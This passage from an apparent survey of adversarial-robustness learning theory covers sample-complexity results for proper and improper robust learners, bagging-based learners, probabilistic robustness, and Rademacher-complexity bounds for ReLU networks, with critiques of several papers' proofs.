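For other classes, vₐ can be much larger than v. Cullina and colleagues consider points with integer coordinates and classifiers that label one point +1 and all others −1. This class has v = 1, since no classifier labels two points +1. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1, take d examples with label −1, where example i has −1 in coordinate i and +1 in every other coordinate. If the coordinates of a classifier's +1 point are all 0 or 1, the classifier is wrong on example i exactly when coordinate i of that point is 0. All 2ᵈ patterns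 of errors occur, so vₐ is at least d.

This class is hard to learn only if the learner must return a member of it. Under the attack, no member classifies any positive example correctly, so the classifier that always outputs −1 does at least as well as every member. A learner that is allowed to return this constant classifier therefore needs no examples.

### One-dimensional classes that defeat every proper learner

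In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it is given, even in the realizable case.

Suppose the perturbation balls of a set of points do not overlap, and that each subset of the points has its own classifier. The classifier outputs −1 at one spot inside the ball of every point in its subset and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a spot. The VC dimension is at most 1, because two spots of the same classifier always receive the same label, and no classifier labels both inputs in any other pair −1. But each classifier is vulnerable on exactly the points in its subset, so every pattern of robust errors occurs.

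The construction against a learner with m examples uses 3m points with label +1 and only the classifiers with exactly m spots. The data are uniform over 2m of the points, and the target classifier has its spots at the other m. The learner sees at most m of the points and must return a classifier with m spots. It can get zero adversarial loss on the sample by placing them all at unseen points, but the sample does not show which unseen points are among the 2m data points, and on average at least half of them are. At least m/2 of the learner's spots are therefore expected to fall on data points, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. With probability at least 1/7, the robust error exceeds 1/8.

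To build a single class for which no sample size is enough, Montasser and colleagues combine one such construction for each sample size m. Classifiers built for one group of points output −1 at the points of all other groups, which makes them useless there and keeps the VC dimension at 1. The construction works for any perturbation budget ε > 0. As with the integer points, the constant classifier +1 solves the problem in the realizable case, where every label is +1 because no classifier in the class outputs −1 on a whole ball.

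The impossibility result requires perturbation sets of unbounded size. If no U(x) has more than k elements, a single call to robust empirical risk minimisation suffices with about v·log(k)/τ examples, up to logarithmic factors, a bound that Montasser attributes to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Montasser and colleagues show that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k. In a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 values, so k can be as large as 17³⁰⁷² and log k about 8,700. The extra factor for proper learners can then be of the same order as the input dimension.

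### Boosting and the dual VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension, under any perturbation map. In the realizable case, their learner first runs robust empirical risk minimisation on every subset of about v training examples. This gives a list of classifiers, each robust on its own subset.

The learner then treats every allowed perturbation of every training input as an example. There may be infinitely many, but when every classifier on the list gives the same answer for two perturbations, the learner keeps only one of them. However we weight the remaining examples, some classifier on the list is wrong on less than a third of the total weight. A boosting algorithm, which repeatedly increases the weight of the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, can therefore combine classifiers from the list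 into a vote in which at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on each perturbation.

A random selection of about v* of these voters changes the share of correct votes at any input by less than 1/18, so the majority is still right. Each voter depends on about v training examples, and the final vote depends on about v·v*. A classifier that is robust on the whole sample but depends on only a few of its examples is likely to be robust on new data as well. The result is a sample complexity of order

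(v·v*/τ)·log(v·v*/τ) + log(1/δ)/τ.

Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that v* < 2^(v + 1), and some classes reach v* = 2^(v + 1) − 1. With v = 10, v* can therefore be 2,047, which makes the leading factor 20,470 instead of 10. For halfspaces, v* is of the same order as d, so the bound grows like d² and is worse than the bound for plain robust empirical risk minimisation. The learner is also impractical because, with v = 10 and 1,000 examples, it must train on the order of 10³⁰ subsets, ignoring constants.

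### Bagging removes the extra factor

Two preprints from 2026 removed the factor v*. In August, Montasser proved that an improper learner reaches a robust error of order (v + log(1/δ))/m in the realizable case. The learner uses bagging, which trains several classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. For each classifier, it picks t at random between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs robust empirical risk minimisation on them. About v* + log(1/δ) classifiers are enough.

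The vote succeeds where a single classifier fails because the adversary has to choose one perturbation against all the voters. Against a single classifier, the best perturbation depends on that classifier's errors, which vary with the training sample. Consider the classifiers that all possible training samples would produce. For each input x, let φ(x) be the perturbed version of x that the largest share of them misclassifies. This map does not depend on any particular sample, so we can treat f(φ(x)) as an ordinary classifier of x. The class of such classifiers has VC dimension at most v, and ordinary learning theory shows that on most inputs only a small share of the voters is wrong at φ(x).

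In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same realizable rate with a different resampling scheme, which they call binomial bagging, and extended it to the agnostic case. They report working independently of Montasser. Their learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2, trains a robust empirical risk minimiser on the examples kept, and takes the exact majority vote over all 2ᵐ possible subsets.

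In the 2019 counterexample, no two classifiers share a spot, so this vote can be wrong at an input only if at least half of the voters are the same classifier. A classifier with spots at ten of the training points can come only from subsets that omit all ten. Only one subset in 1,024 does, so that classifier can never make up half of the voters. The general proof extends this counting argument to any class.

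### Counting the leave-one-out mistakes

Suppose some classifier in the class is robust on a sample of m examples. For each example, we form the vote from the other m − 1 and test it on the one left out. Let q be the number of examples on which this test fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q ≤ 60v for every such sample.

For each failed example i, fix one perturbation zᵢ, called the witness, on which the vote is wrong. At least half of the 2^(m − 1) subsets without example i, and so at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ subsets, produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Averaged over all subsets, the number of witnesses a classifier gets wrong is therefore at least q/4. Since no classifier can be wrong on more than q witnesses, at least 1/16 of all subsets must produce classifiers that are wrong on at least q/5 of them. If the share were smaller, the average would fall below q/4.

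The VC dimension limits how varied these errors can be. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, classifiers from a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)ᵛ different patterns of right and wrong answers on q fixed inputs, for q ≥ v. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors therefore comes from at least

2ᵐ / (16·(eq/v)ᵛ)

different subsets. But if a subset contains example i, its classifier is right on every allowed perturbation of that example, including zᵢ. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do. Comparing the two counts gives

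2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)ᵛ.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be much larger than v. Hanneke and Shaeiri's constant of 60 holds for every v, but for large v the same inequality limits q to about 32v.

A left-out example is statistically no different from a new one, so a vote trained on m − 1 examples has an expected robust error of at most 60v/m. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on each initial part of the sample with at least about m/4 examples, then take a majority of these votes.

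The adversary affects the proof only through the witnesses, of which there are at most m, one for each failed example. The number and size of the other available perturbations do not matter, so neither ε nor the attack norm appears in the bound. The argument does not work for a single robust empirical risk minimiser, because the adversary would then choose its witnesses after seeing the classifier, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma counts patterns only on inputs fixed in advance.

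The constant still matters in practice. For halfspaces on CIFAR-10, v = 3,073 and m = 50,000, so the bound 60v/m is about 3.7, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% would take about 1.8 million examples.

### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, let R° be the smallest robust error in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri bound the learner's robust error, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

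R° + C·( √(R°·(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m )

for a universal constant C. The number of examples needed to come within τ of R° is therefore at most of order (v + log(1/δ))/τ², and it falls to (v + log(1/δ))/τ when R° is zero. Intermediate values help too. If R° = 0.1, close to what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for CIFAR-10, and τ = 0.01, the leading terms add up to about 1,100v, compared with 10,000v from the general formula.

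A simple majority is too crude here because it discards how close each vote was. The learner records the share of voters that answer +1 and averages this share over votes trained on initial segments of the sample, which range from one third to two thirds of its length. It then uses the last third of the sample to choose the share at which the answer switches from −1 to +1. This choice adds little to the sample complexity because the learner is fitting only one number.

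Montasser also covers the agnostic case by reducing it to the realizable one, but the reduction multiplies v by log² m in the error bound. For m = 50,000, this factor is about 117.

### What the vote costs to run

Hanneke and Shaeiri's exact learner is meant for the proof and is impractical to run, since the number of subsets has 15,052 digits for 50,000 examples. They show that a random selection of about v* + log(m/δ) subsets for each initial part of the sample is enough. There are about 3m/4 initial parts, so this version still calls robust empirical risk minimisation about m·(v* + log(m/δ)) times. Montasser's learner chooses the initial part at random for each voter and needs only v* + log(1/δ) calls in total, up to a constant.

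| Learner | Examples for robust error τ, up to constants | Calls to robust empirical risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Single minimiser (Cullina and colleagues) | vₐ·log(vₐ/τ)/τ², agnostic | 1 |
| Boosting (Montasser and colleagues, 2019) | (v·v*/τ)·log(v·v*/τ), realizable | order mᵛ |
| Bootstrap bagging (Montasser, 2026) | v/τ, realizable | order v* |
| Binomial bagging, exact (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | v/τ, realizable; v/τ², agnostic | all subsets |

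(The table omits the terms in δ.)

The dual dimension therefore now affects the amount of computation instead of the number of examples, and Montasser proves that this dependence cannot be removed in general. For every v, he constructs classes with v* = 2^(v + 1) − 1 on which a learner limited to v* − 1 calls has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. In these classes, for any v* − 1 classifiers, there are two inputs with different correct labels to which each classifier gives the same label. The learner cannot tell which of the two is positive, so it can only guess, and the adversary can move test examples onto these inputs. By contrast, in ordinary PAC learning, a majority vote over three empirical risk minimisers is enough.

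This lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through the minimiser. A learner that exploits the structure of a particular class may need fewer calls. For halfspaces, one call suffices, and the gain from bagging is at most logarithmic.

For some classes, the learner can also convert the majority vote back into a member of the class. The projection number is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection disagree with it. When this number is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri give a proper robust learner that uses (k·v·log k + log(1/δ))/τ examples, up to a constant factor. The class in the 2019 counterexample must therefore have an infinite projection number.

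All these counts are for exact calls, whereas adversarial training with PGD only approximates them. If a voter is not robust on its own training examples, the proof step that links errors to omitted examples fails. The voters can still be trained in parallel, unlike those in boosting. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks reduces robust overfitting in practice, and neither preprint includes experiments.

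### Why Gaussian data can still cost more

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". In the Gaussian model, however, robust learning can need about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they compare robust learning with different baselines.

Even without an adversary, learning halfspaces to error τ requires about d/τ examples on the worst distribution. This distribution is supported on d + 1 points that halfspaces can label in every way. One point has probability 1 − 4τ, and the other d share the remaining 4τ equally. A sample of d/(8τ) examples contains on average d/2 draws from these d rare points, so on average the learner misses at least half of them. If their labels are random, it gets half of the missed ones wrong, for an expected error of at least τ. Moving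 the points far apart makes any attack of fixed size harmless without making the problem easier, so robust learning needs the same number of examples here.

An ordinary learner needs far fewer examples when the data are Gaussian. In the case with 100 million dimensions and a target error of 1%, it needed 1 example, and the adversary raised that number to 117. The distribution-free rate d/τ for the same target is 10 billion examples, before constants.

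Sample complexity on the separated data of Bhattacharjee and colleagues is closer to that rate. On the hardest such distributions, a robust learner needs about d/τ examples and gains nothing from the large margin that helps an ordinary learner. Robustness can thus remove the reduction in sample size that benign data allow, but it cannot raise the number of examples needed above the ordinary worst case by more than a constant factor.

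The distribution-free theorems therefore do not explain the gap on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training does much better on natural images than its worst-case bound suggests, and robust training may lose part of that advantage. Robust training may also do worse because it returns a single network, a possibility the proper-learning counterexample allows. We cannot determine from the theorems how much each of these contributes.

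Distribution-free bounds can also depend on the perturbation map. Montasser and colleagues prove a lower bound in terms of the robust shattering dimension. This dimension counts only points that the class can label in every way while giving each point and a whole set of perturbations the same label. It is never larger than v and can be much smaller when the perturbation sets are large. Montasser and colleagues did not know whether this dimension also gives an upper bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the optimal rate for a given class and perturbation map as an open problem.

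### What follows for neural networks

A ReLU network with a fixed architecture has a finite VC dimension, which by standard results is the number of weights times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. The 2026 theorems therefore apply to such networks under any attack norm and budget. The input dimension matters only because it adds weights to the first layer.

However, the bounds are too loose to be useful as numerical guarantees. A network with 10 million weights has v of at least that order, so v/m is about 200 for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Even with the 300 million synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues used, 60v/m is still about 2. Norm-based bounds for deep networks are designed to avoid this dependence on the number of weights.

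The theorems also do not cover the usual practice of training one network. A guarantee for a single adversarially trained network would follow from a bound on the adversarial VC dimension vₐ, but Cullina and colleagues left its value for networks to future work. The counterexample shows that a small v alone is not enough. The vote also looks impractical at this scale. According to Montasser, v* is at most polynomial in v for feed-forward networks with threshold units, but when v is in the millions, even a number of training runs linear in v is infeasible.

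### Resisting most perturbations

A learner can also aim for partial robustness. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats probabilistic robustness as a balance between average and worst-case performance. A classifier counts as correct on an example if it gives the right label on all but a small share of the allowed perturbations, such as 1%, measured under a fixed distribution over them.

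This change removes the difficulty from the 2019 counterexample. Each classifier there is vulnerable only at isolated points, and a perturbation drawn uniformly from the ball has zero probability of landing on one, so every classifier that a proper learner could choose by minimising the training loss now has zero error.

The saving is just as large in the Gaussian example with 100 million dimensions. There, the single-example classifier has an average margin of 4 standard deviations, and the worst ℓ∞ perturbation reduces it by 40. A uniformly random perturbation of the same size changes the margin by about 0.003 standard deviations, because its effects on different coordinates mostly cancel. A classifier therefore needs hardly more margin to resist 99.9% of perturbations than to achieve ordinary accuracy, and one training example is enough, compared with 117 for full robustness.

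But proper learners still fail on some classes of finite VC dimension under the relaxed goal. Suppose that in each ball all classifiers answer −1 on the same region, which covers exactly 1% of the perturbations. Suppose also that each classifier's isolated spots are enlarged into tiny regions of its own, which push its share of wrong answers just above 1%. The VC dimension is still 1, and the original argument applies again. Testing the learner at a slightly more lenient threshold, such as 2%, would remove this particular obstacle.

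For full robustness, the analogous concession is to compare the learner at budget ε with the best classifier at a slightly larger budget (1 + α)ε. Earlier bounds for this setting contained a term in d·log(1 + 1/α). Montasser's result removes this term and does not require the concession, although his learner is still improper.

Probabilistic robustness is an adequate goal when the perturbations do not depend on the classifier, as with sensor noise. An attacker who searches for a mistake can still use the remaining 1% of perturbations. In the Gaussian example, the classifier trained on a single example resists almost every random perturbation but fails on nearly every input under the worst perturbation.

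## Networks with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer computes k weighted sums of its input, applies an activation function to each, and adds up the results using output weights. Awasthi and colleagues began with a single ReLU unit, which outputs (w·x)₊, the larger of w·x and 0. The worst perturbation still has a closed form for a single unit, but generally not for a whole network, and the bounds for networks are much weaker.

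### A single ReLU unit

The output of a ReLU unit never falls as w·x grows, so the adversary attacks it in the same way as a linear classifier. It shifts w·x by ε‖w‖ᵣ*, down on a positive example and up on a negative one, so the worst-case margin is

y·(w·x − yε‖w‖ᵣ*)₊.

For weights with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

AdvRad ≤ Rad_T + εWD/(2√m),

where D is the dimension factor from the linear theorem and Rad_T is the ordinary complexity of the linear class on a subset T of the sample. T contains every negative example, but only those positive examples with ‖x‖ᵣ > ε. The proof removes the ReLU with Talagrand's contraction lemma and applies the linear theorem to what is left. (The sum in Rad_T can be divided by m, as the proof allows. The paper divides it by the size of T, which gives a looser bound.)

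Positive examples with norm below ε do not help the class fit the random signs. The adversary can move them to the origin, where the unit outputs 0 whatever its weights, so every function in the class has the same worst-case margin on them. Negative examples near the origin can still help, because the adversary raises the output to about ε‖w‖ᵣ*, which varies between classifiers.

The floor at zero also keeps the attack from changing the output on some negative examples. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), the attack is ℓ2 with ε = 0.5, and the sample is the five points used for the linear classifier. On the two positive points, the attack lowers the output from 2.0 to 1.5 and from 0.6 to 0.1. Two of the negative points have w·x = −1.4 and −0.8, and their outputs stay at 0. The third has w·x = −0.45, and its output rises from 0 to 0.05.

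The theorem matters mainly as a step towards networks. For images, dropping the small positive examples makes almost no difference, because under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 only nearly black images are small enough to drop. A single ReLU unit is also not a useful classifier. Its output is never negative, so its margin on a negative example is never positive, and the ρ-margin loss there is always 1.

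The lower bound uses the attacked outputs oᵢ(w) = (w·xᵢ − yᵢε‖w‖ᵣ*)₊:

AdvRad ≥ (1/(2√2·m)) · max over ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W of √(Σᵢ oᵢ(w)²).

Awasthi and colleagues prove it by fixing the direction of w before drawing the random signs and letting only its length depend on them. The best length is the largest allowed if Σ σᵢoᵢ is positive, and zero otherwise. The expected maximum is therefore half the expected absolute value of that sum, and Khintchine's inequality bounds that expected value from below.

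The dimension factor appears when many examples have a large attacked output under the same weights. Let w have the largest dual norm in the class, WD, and suppose that n examples have an attacked output of at least c·εWD. Then

AdvRad ≥ c·εWD·√n/(2√2·m),

which is of order εWD/√m if n is a fixed share of m. (The paper prints n in place of √n. That bound would not shrink as the sample grows, and it would contradict the upper bound.)

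Images easily meet this condition. When p > r*, a weight vector w with equal positive entries attains the largest dual norm. Pixel values are never negative, so w·x is at least 0 for every image, and the attack raises the output on every negative example to at least εWD. If half of the examples are negative, the lower bound is εWD/(4√m), which is half of the attack term in the upper bound.

Awasthi and colleagues leave open how close the two bounds are in general, and they can be far apart. With m perpendicular examples of length 1, p = 2 and a budget close to zero, the best weights are equal on the examples whose random sign is +1. These are about half of the examples, so the true complexity is about W/√(2m). The upper bound is W/√m, and the lower bound is W/(2√2·m). With 10,000 examples, the upper bound is 1.4 times the true value, while the lower bound is 200 times too small because it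 uses a single direction chosen before the signs are known.

### A covering bound for k neurons

The network class consists of the functions

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼφ(wⱼ·x), with ‖u‖₁ ≤ Λ and ‖wⱼ‖ₚ ≤ W for each of the k neurons.

The activation φ must satisfy φ(0) = 0 and have a slope of at most 1. The ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent qualify, but the sigmoid does not, since it equals ½ at zero. (A steeper activation multiplies the bound by its largest slope.) If B is the largest ‖xᵢ‖ᵣ in the sample, the argument of Awasthi and colleagues gives

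AdvRad ≤ (ΛWD(B + ε)/√m) · (1 + √(k(d + 1)·log(36m))).

The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite one. A ball of radius R in n dimensions can be covered by at most (3R/t)ⁿ balls of radius t. Awasthi and colleagues cover the set of output weights with balls of radius Λ/(2√m), and the set of weight vectors for each neuron with balls of radius W/(2√m). Choosing one centre from each cover gives N networks, where N is at most (6√m)^(k + dk). Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of this finite class by its largest output, ΛWD(B + ε), times √((2 log N)/m).

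It remains to bound the error from replacing a network f by its nearest neighbour f° in the finite class. The two networks generally have different worst perturbations, which seems to make them hard to compare. But the minimum of f over the ball is at most its value at the point x° where f° is smallest, so

min f − min f° ≤ f(x°) − f°(x°).

Both networks on the right have the same input, so their outputs differ only because their weights differ. The same argument works with f and f° exchanged. The error is at most ΛWD(B + ε)/√m, which accounts for the 1 in the bound. The proof does not require identifying the worst perturbation.

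(The paper prints the logarithm as log 36 in the main text and as log(9m) in the appendix, but the covers it chooses give log(36m). For m = 50,000, log 36 understates the square root by a factor of two. A finer argument with covers at many scales would remove the dependence on m, though with a different constant. The paper also has d(k + 1) in place of k(d + 1), because it counts the output weights as d numbers instead of k.)

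Choosing p ≤ r* still makes D equal to 1, but the factor √(dk) remains. It comes from the number of weights the covers must specify, which is the same for every norm.

That factor is probably an artefact of the proof, at least in part, because it remains when ε = 0. Without an attack, the output is linear in u, so the best u puts all of Λ on a single neuron. The ordinary complexity of the network class is therefore at most 2Λ times that of the linear class, for any number of neurons. With p = r = 2, d = 3,072, k = 100 and m = 50,000, the covering bound at ε = 0 is about 1,050 times larger than this bound. This argument fails under attack because the worst x′ depends on all the neurons together, so the worst-case margin is no longer linear in u.

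Part of the dimension dependence is inherent to the network class, because the class contains the linear classifiers. Two ReLU neurons with weights w and −w and output weights Λ/2 and −Λ/2 compute (Λ/2)·w·x. The linear theorem therefore implies that the class has adversarial complexity at least εΛWD/(4√(2m)). Yin and colleagues had already shown that dimension dependence under ℓ∞ attacks extends to nonlinear networks. But the lower bound from the linear theorem contains D and not √(dk), so a suitable choice of p might still remove the dimension dependence.

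For samples of realistic size, a much simpler bound is better. A perturbation within the budget changes the output of the network by at most ΛWDε, so

AdvRad ≤ ordinary complexity + ΛWDε.

The last term does not shrink as the sample grows. However, for images of length 27.7, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the same k, d and m, this bound is 0.75ΛW and the covering bound is 265ΛW. The covering bound is smaller only above about 27 billion examples.

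### Where the worst perturbation lies

To remove the factor √(dk), Awasthi and colleagues study the worst perturbation of a ReLU network's input directly. They prove that some worst perturbation puts x′ on the boundary of the ball when ‖x‖ᵣ ≥ ε or k < d. Otherwise, some worst perturbation puts x′ either on the boundary or at the origin.

Their proof moves x′ through the regions in which the network is linear, but there is a shorter argument. Without intercepts, a ReLU network satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every c ≥ 0, so the margin along any ray from the origin is proportional to the distance from the origin. Suppose a worst x′ lies strictly inside the ball and is not the origin. Its margin must be 0, since otherwise a small move outwards or inwards along the ray would lower it. The margin is then 0 along the whole ray, so the adversary can move x′ out to the boundary without changing the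 margin.

The origin lies strictly inside the ball only if ‖x‖ᵣ < ε. If k < d as well, some direction is perpendicular to all k weight vectors, and x′ can move from the origin to the boundary in that direction while the output stays at 0.

Awasthi and colleagues infer that adversarial perturbations on real data can be expected always to have norm ε. This inference depends on the network having no intercepts, but most networks in practice have them. In one dimension, two neurons with intercepts can compute |x − 3|. For a positive example at x = 3.2 and a budget of 1, the only worst perturbation moves the example to x′ = 3, which is strictly inside the allowed interval [2.2, 4.2].

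Which neurons are on, off or exactly at zero then determines the worst point, provided that 1 < r < ∞. For r = 2 and a positive example, let x_Z be the projection of x onto the span of the weight vectors of the neurons at zero. Let g be the part of Σ uⱼwⱼ, summed over the neurons that are on, that is perpendicular to this span. If g is not zero,

x′ = x − x_Z − √(ε² − ‖x_Z‖₂²)·g/‖g‖₂.

The adversary uses part of its budget to bring some neurons exactly to zero and the rest of the budget to lower the output of the neurons that stay active.

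Suppose a network takes inputs in the plane and has two hidden neurons with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and output weights of 1, so that f(x) = (x₁)₊ + (x₂)₊. Let x = (0.3, 2) be a positive example, with ε = 1. The output is 2.3 before the attack. Neuron 2 stays on for every allowed perturbation, which leaves three cases for neuron 1.

| Assumed state of neuron 1 | x′ from the formula | Actual state of neuron 1 at x′ | Output |
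|---|---|---|---|
| on | (−0.41, 1.29) | off | 1.29 |
| off | (0.3, 1) | on | 1.30 |
| zero | (0, 1.05) | zero | 1.05 |

Only the last case is consistent, and it gives the lowest output. Lowering x₁ reduces the output while neuron 1 is on, but once x₁ reaches 0, lowering it further uses budget without reducing the output. If the same point had label −1, the adversary would raise the output instead. Both neurons would then be on, with x′ = (1.01, 2.71) and an output of 3.71.

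The formula does not make the attack easy to compute, because it requires knowing the pattern of states in advance, and k neurons have up to 3ᵏ patterns. Xiao and colleagues add that closed-form solutions become intractable in deeper networks, so it is unclear how to extend this approach to them.

### Grouping the examples by pattern

For a given network, Awasthi and colleagues group the training examples by the pattern of on, zero and off neurons under the worst perturbation. Within a group, the same neurons are on, so the network is linear there and the arguments for linear classifiers seem to apply. Let Π* be the largest number of groups that any network in the class produces, and C* the number of different groupings that the class can produce. If 1 < r < ∞ and every example has ‖xᵢ‖ᵣ ≥ ε, their theorem states

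AdvRad ≤ (ΛWD(B* + ε)/√m) · C*·√Π*,

where B* is the largest ‖xᵢ‖ₚ* in the sample. (The appendix proves this with an extra factor and a larger norm of the data.) The root of Π* appears because the proof adds up the square roots of the group sizes, and this sum is at most √(Π*m). The dimension d appears only in D, which a suitable p sets to 1.

The proof assumes that all examples in a group have the same worst perturbation. This is true for r = 2 if they also have the same label and no neuron is at zero, but not in general. In the two-neuron network above, (0.3, 2) and (0.5, 2) have the same pattern, but the attack moves the first by (−0.3, −0.95) and the second by (−0.5, −0.87).

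C* is a bigger problem because the paper doesn't bound it and it can be very large. Even a single neuron in the plane can divide m points into active and inactive sets in about m ways when the budget is small. The bound then grows like √m as the sample grows, whereas the bound for a single ReLU unit falls like 1/√m.

The factor C* appears because the proof adds up the complexities of all groupings, when it needs only the largest. A standard argument for finite unions would replace this factor with an additive term of order √(log C*). But for k neurons and a large sample, log C* can grow like dk·log m, which brings back the factor √(dk·log m) from the covering bound.

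### ε-adversarial shattering

Awasthi and colleagues introduce a new version of shattering to bound Π*. The ε-adversarial growth function counts the different patterns that the attacked examples induce on a given network's neurons. A sample ε-adversarially shatters a set of neurons if, for every subset of them, there is an example in the sample for which exactly that subset stays on under attack. As in the dual VC dimension, the examples label the neurons.

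The attack itself may limit the number of patterns. Without an attack, examples in d dimensions can shatter up to d neurons. Under attack, a neuron stays on for a positive example only if it had some margin before the attack. Classical results on fat shattering, which requires every label to hold with a margin, give a bound on the number of shattered points that depends on the margin instead of the dimension.

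Awasthi and colleagues support this with two lemmas. One adapts the Sauer–Shelah lemma: if no neuron is ever at zero and the sample can shatter at most t of the k neurons, the growth function is at most

(k choose 0) + (k choose 1) + … + (k choose t),

which is roughly kᵗ for small t. The other limits t for an ℓ2 attack on neurons with mutually perpendicular weight vectors, each at least w_min long, and output weights of 1. For p = 2 it states

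t ≤ 4τ²B²/(ε²·w_min²),

where τ² is an assumed limit on the sum of all squared weights. If everything except ε is held fixed, t is at most of order 1/ε², so Π* is at most k^(O(1/ε²)), whatever the dimension.

### Why the 1/ε² limit fails

The limit on t comes from the assumption about τ and not from the attack. Suppose that all t weight vectors have length ω and that q neurons stay on for an example x. Each of these must have wⱼ·x > εω/√q, and each of the others wⱼ·x < 0. Adding the inequalities for the neurons that are on and subtracting the rest gives

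(sum of the on weight vectors − sum of the off ones)·x > εω√q.

The left side is at most ω√t·B, by Pythagoras, because the vectors are perpendicular. For a typical subset, q is about t/2, so both sides grow like √t, and the inequality only requires B to exceed about 0.7ε. Awasthi and colleagues obtain a limit on t by replacing ω√t on the left with the constant τ. But ω√t is at most τ by assumption, so t ≤ τ²/ω² holds even without an attack or data. Since B ≥ ε, the limit in the lemma is at least four times this trivial one.

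Shattering requires hardly any margin. For example, with the two neurons above and ε = 1, the four positive examples (0.8, 0.8), (1.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1.1) and (−0.8, −0.8) leave both neurons on, only the first on, only the second on, and neither on, respectively. Each example has length at most 1.14. The same construction shatters d perpendicular neurons in d dimensions at any budget, using examples only slightly longer than ε, so the number of shattered neurons can grow with the dimension even when B/ε stays fixed.

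For p < 2, the assumption about τ is weaker, and the trivial bound on t contains a power of d. The lemma can then improve on the trivial bound, but only for sparse examples. This is because the lemma's bound depends on the ℓp norm of the data, which contains the same power of d when the examples are dense.

The other premises also have problems. Awasthi and colleagues deduce from the perpendicular weights that no neuron is ever at zero, but the table above shows a counterexample. With output weights of 1, the network never outputs a negative number, so it cannot predict the label −1. The derivation also covers only positive examples, for which the attack lowers the output.

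The two lemmas also cannot be combined, because the adapted Sauer–Shelah lemma needs a limit on every subset of neurons when the adversary attacks the whole network, while the other lemma considers an attack on the t neurons alone. In a larger network, the adversary spreads its budget over all q neurons that are on, so each needs a margin of only εω/√q, which can be tiny when q is large.

Even if the limit on t held, the resulting count would be too large to give a useful bound. For p = 2, the limit is never below 4. With k = 100 and t = 4, the sum of binomial coefficients is about 4.1 million, but the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 can form at most 50,000 groups. At that maximum, √Π* equals √m and cancels the 1/√m in the theorem, so the bound no longer shrinks as the sample grows.

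The bound also gets worse as the budget shrinks, even though the problem gets easier because the adversarial complexity approaches the ordinary one as ε goes to zero. If all constants were 1, so that t = 1/ε², then reducing ε from 1/2 to 1/4 would raise t from 4 to 16 and the count for 100 neurons from 4.1 million to about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. This happens because the margin that limits the number of patterns comes from the attack, so a weaker attack gives a weaker limit. Since patterns need counting only because there is an attack, a better bound would multiply only ε by the count, so that the count's effect could vanish with the budget. The theorem instead multiplies B* + ε by the count, which also inflates the ordinary part of the complexity.

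Awasthi and colleagues call adversarial shattering the key to general dimension-independent bounds, but no later work appears to have developed it. The earlier paper *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2019) also uses growth functions, for networks whose neurons output only a sign. It relates the network's growth function to those of its neurons and combines this relation with the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces, which is d + 1 and so depends on the dimension.

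In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe the grouping bound as independent of the network's width, although it requires additional assumptions. The width k does not appear explicitly in this bound, but both C* and Π* can grow with k. Their own bound again uses covering numbers and depends only logarithmically on width and dimension, apart from the effect of the attack norm on the size of the perturbed inputs.

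## Deep networks

The robust margin bound applies to deep networks as it stands, but it is only useful together with a bound on AdvRad(F). A network of depth L computes

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W₁x) …)),

where Wⱼ is the weight matrix of layer j and the activation φ acts on each neuron separately, with φ(0) = 0 and a slope of at most 1. Depth counts weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. Layer j has hⱼ neurons, h₀ is the input dimension d, and a binary classifier has h_L = 1. The class limits each matrix's Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) to Mⱼ.

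### Why layer-by-layer proofs break

For ordinary networks, a standard proof removes one layer at a time. The complexity of a network of depth L is at most 2M_L times that of a network of depth L − 1 on the same examples. Repeating this step down to the linear first layer gives a complexity bound of order 2ᴸ·B·∏Mⱼ/√m, where B is the largest input length and ∏Mⱼ is the product of the limits over all layers. According to Xiao and colleagues, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) reduced the factor 2ᴸ to √L.

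This argument works only if the examples stay the same at every step. Under attack, the adversary chooses the input x′ that is worst for the whole network, and removing a layer generally changes that input. For example, suppose the first layers output x for every positive number x and the last layer multiplies by −1. At x = 1 with label +1 and ε = 0.5, an adversary attacking only the first layers moves the input down to 0.5, while one attacking the whole network moves it up to 1.5. The complexity of the shorter network under attack is therefore measured on different inputs from the complexity of the longer one.

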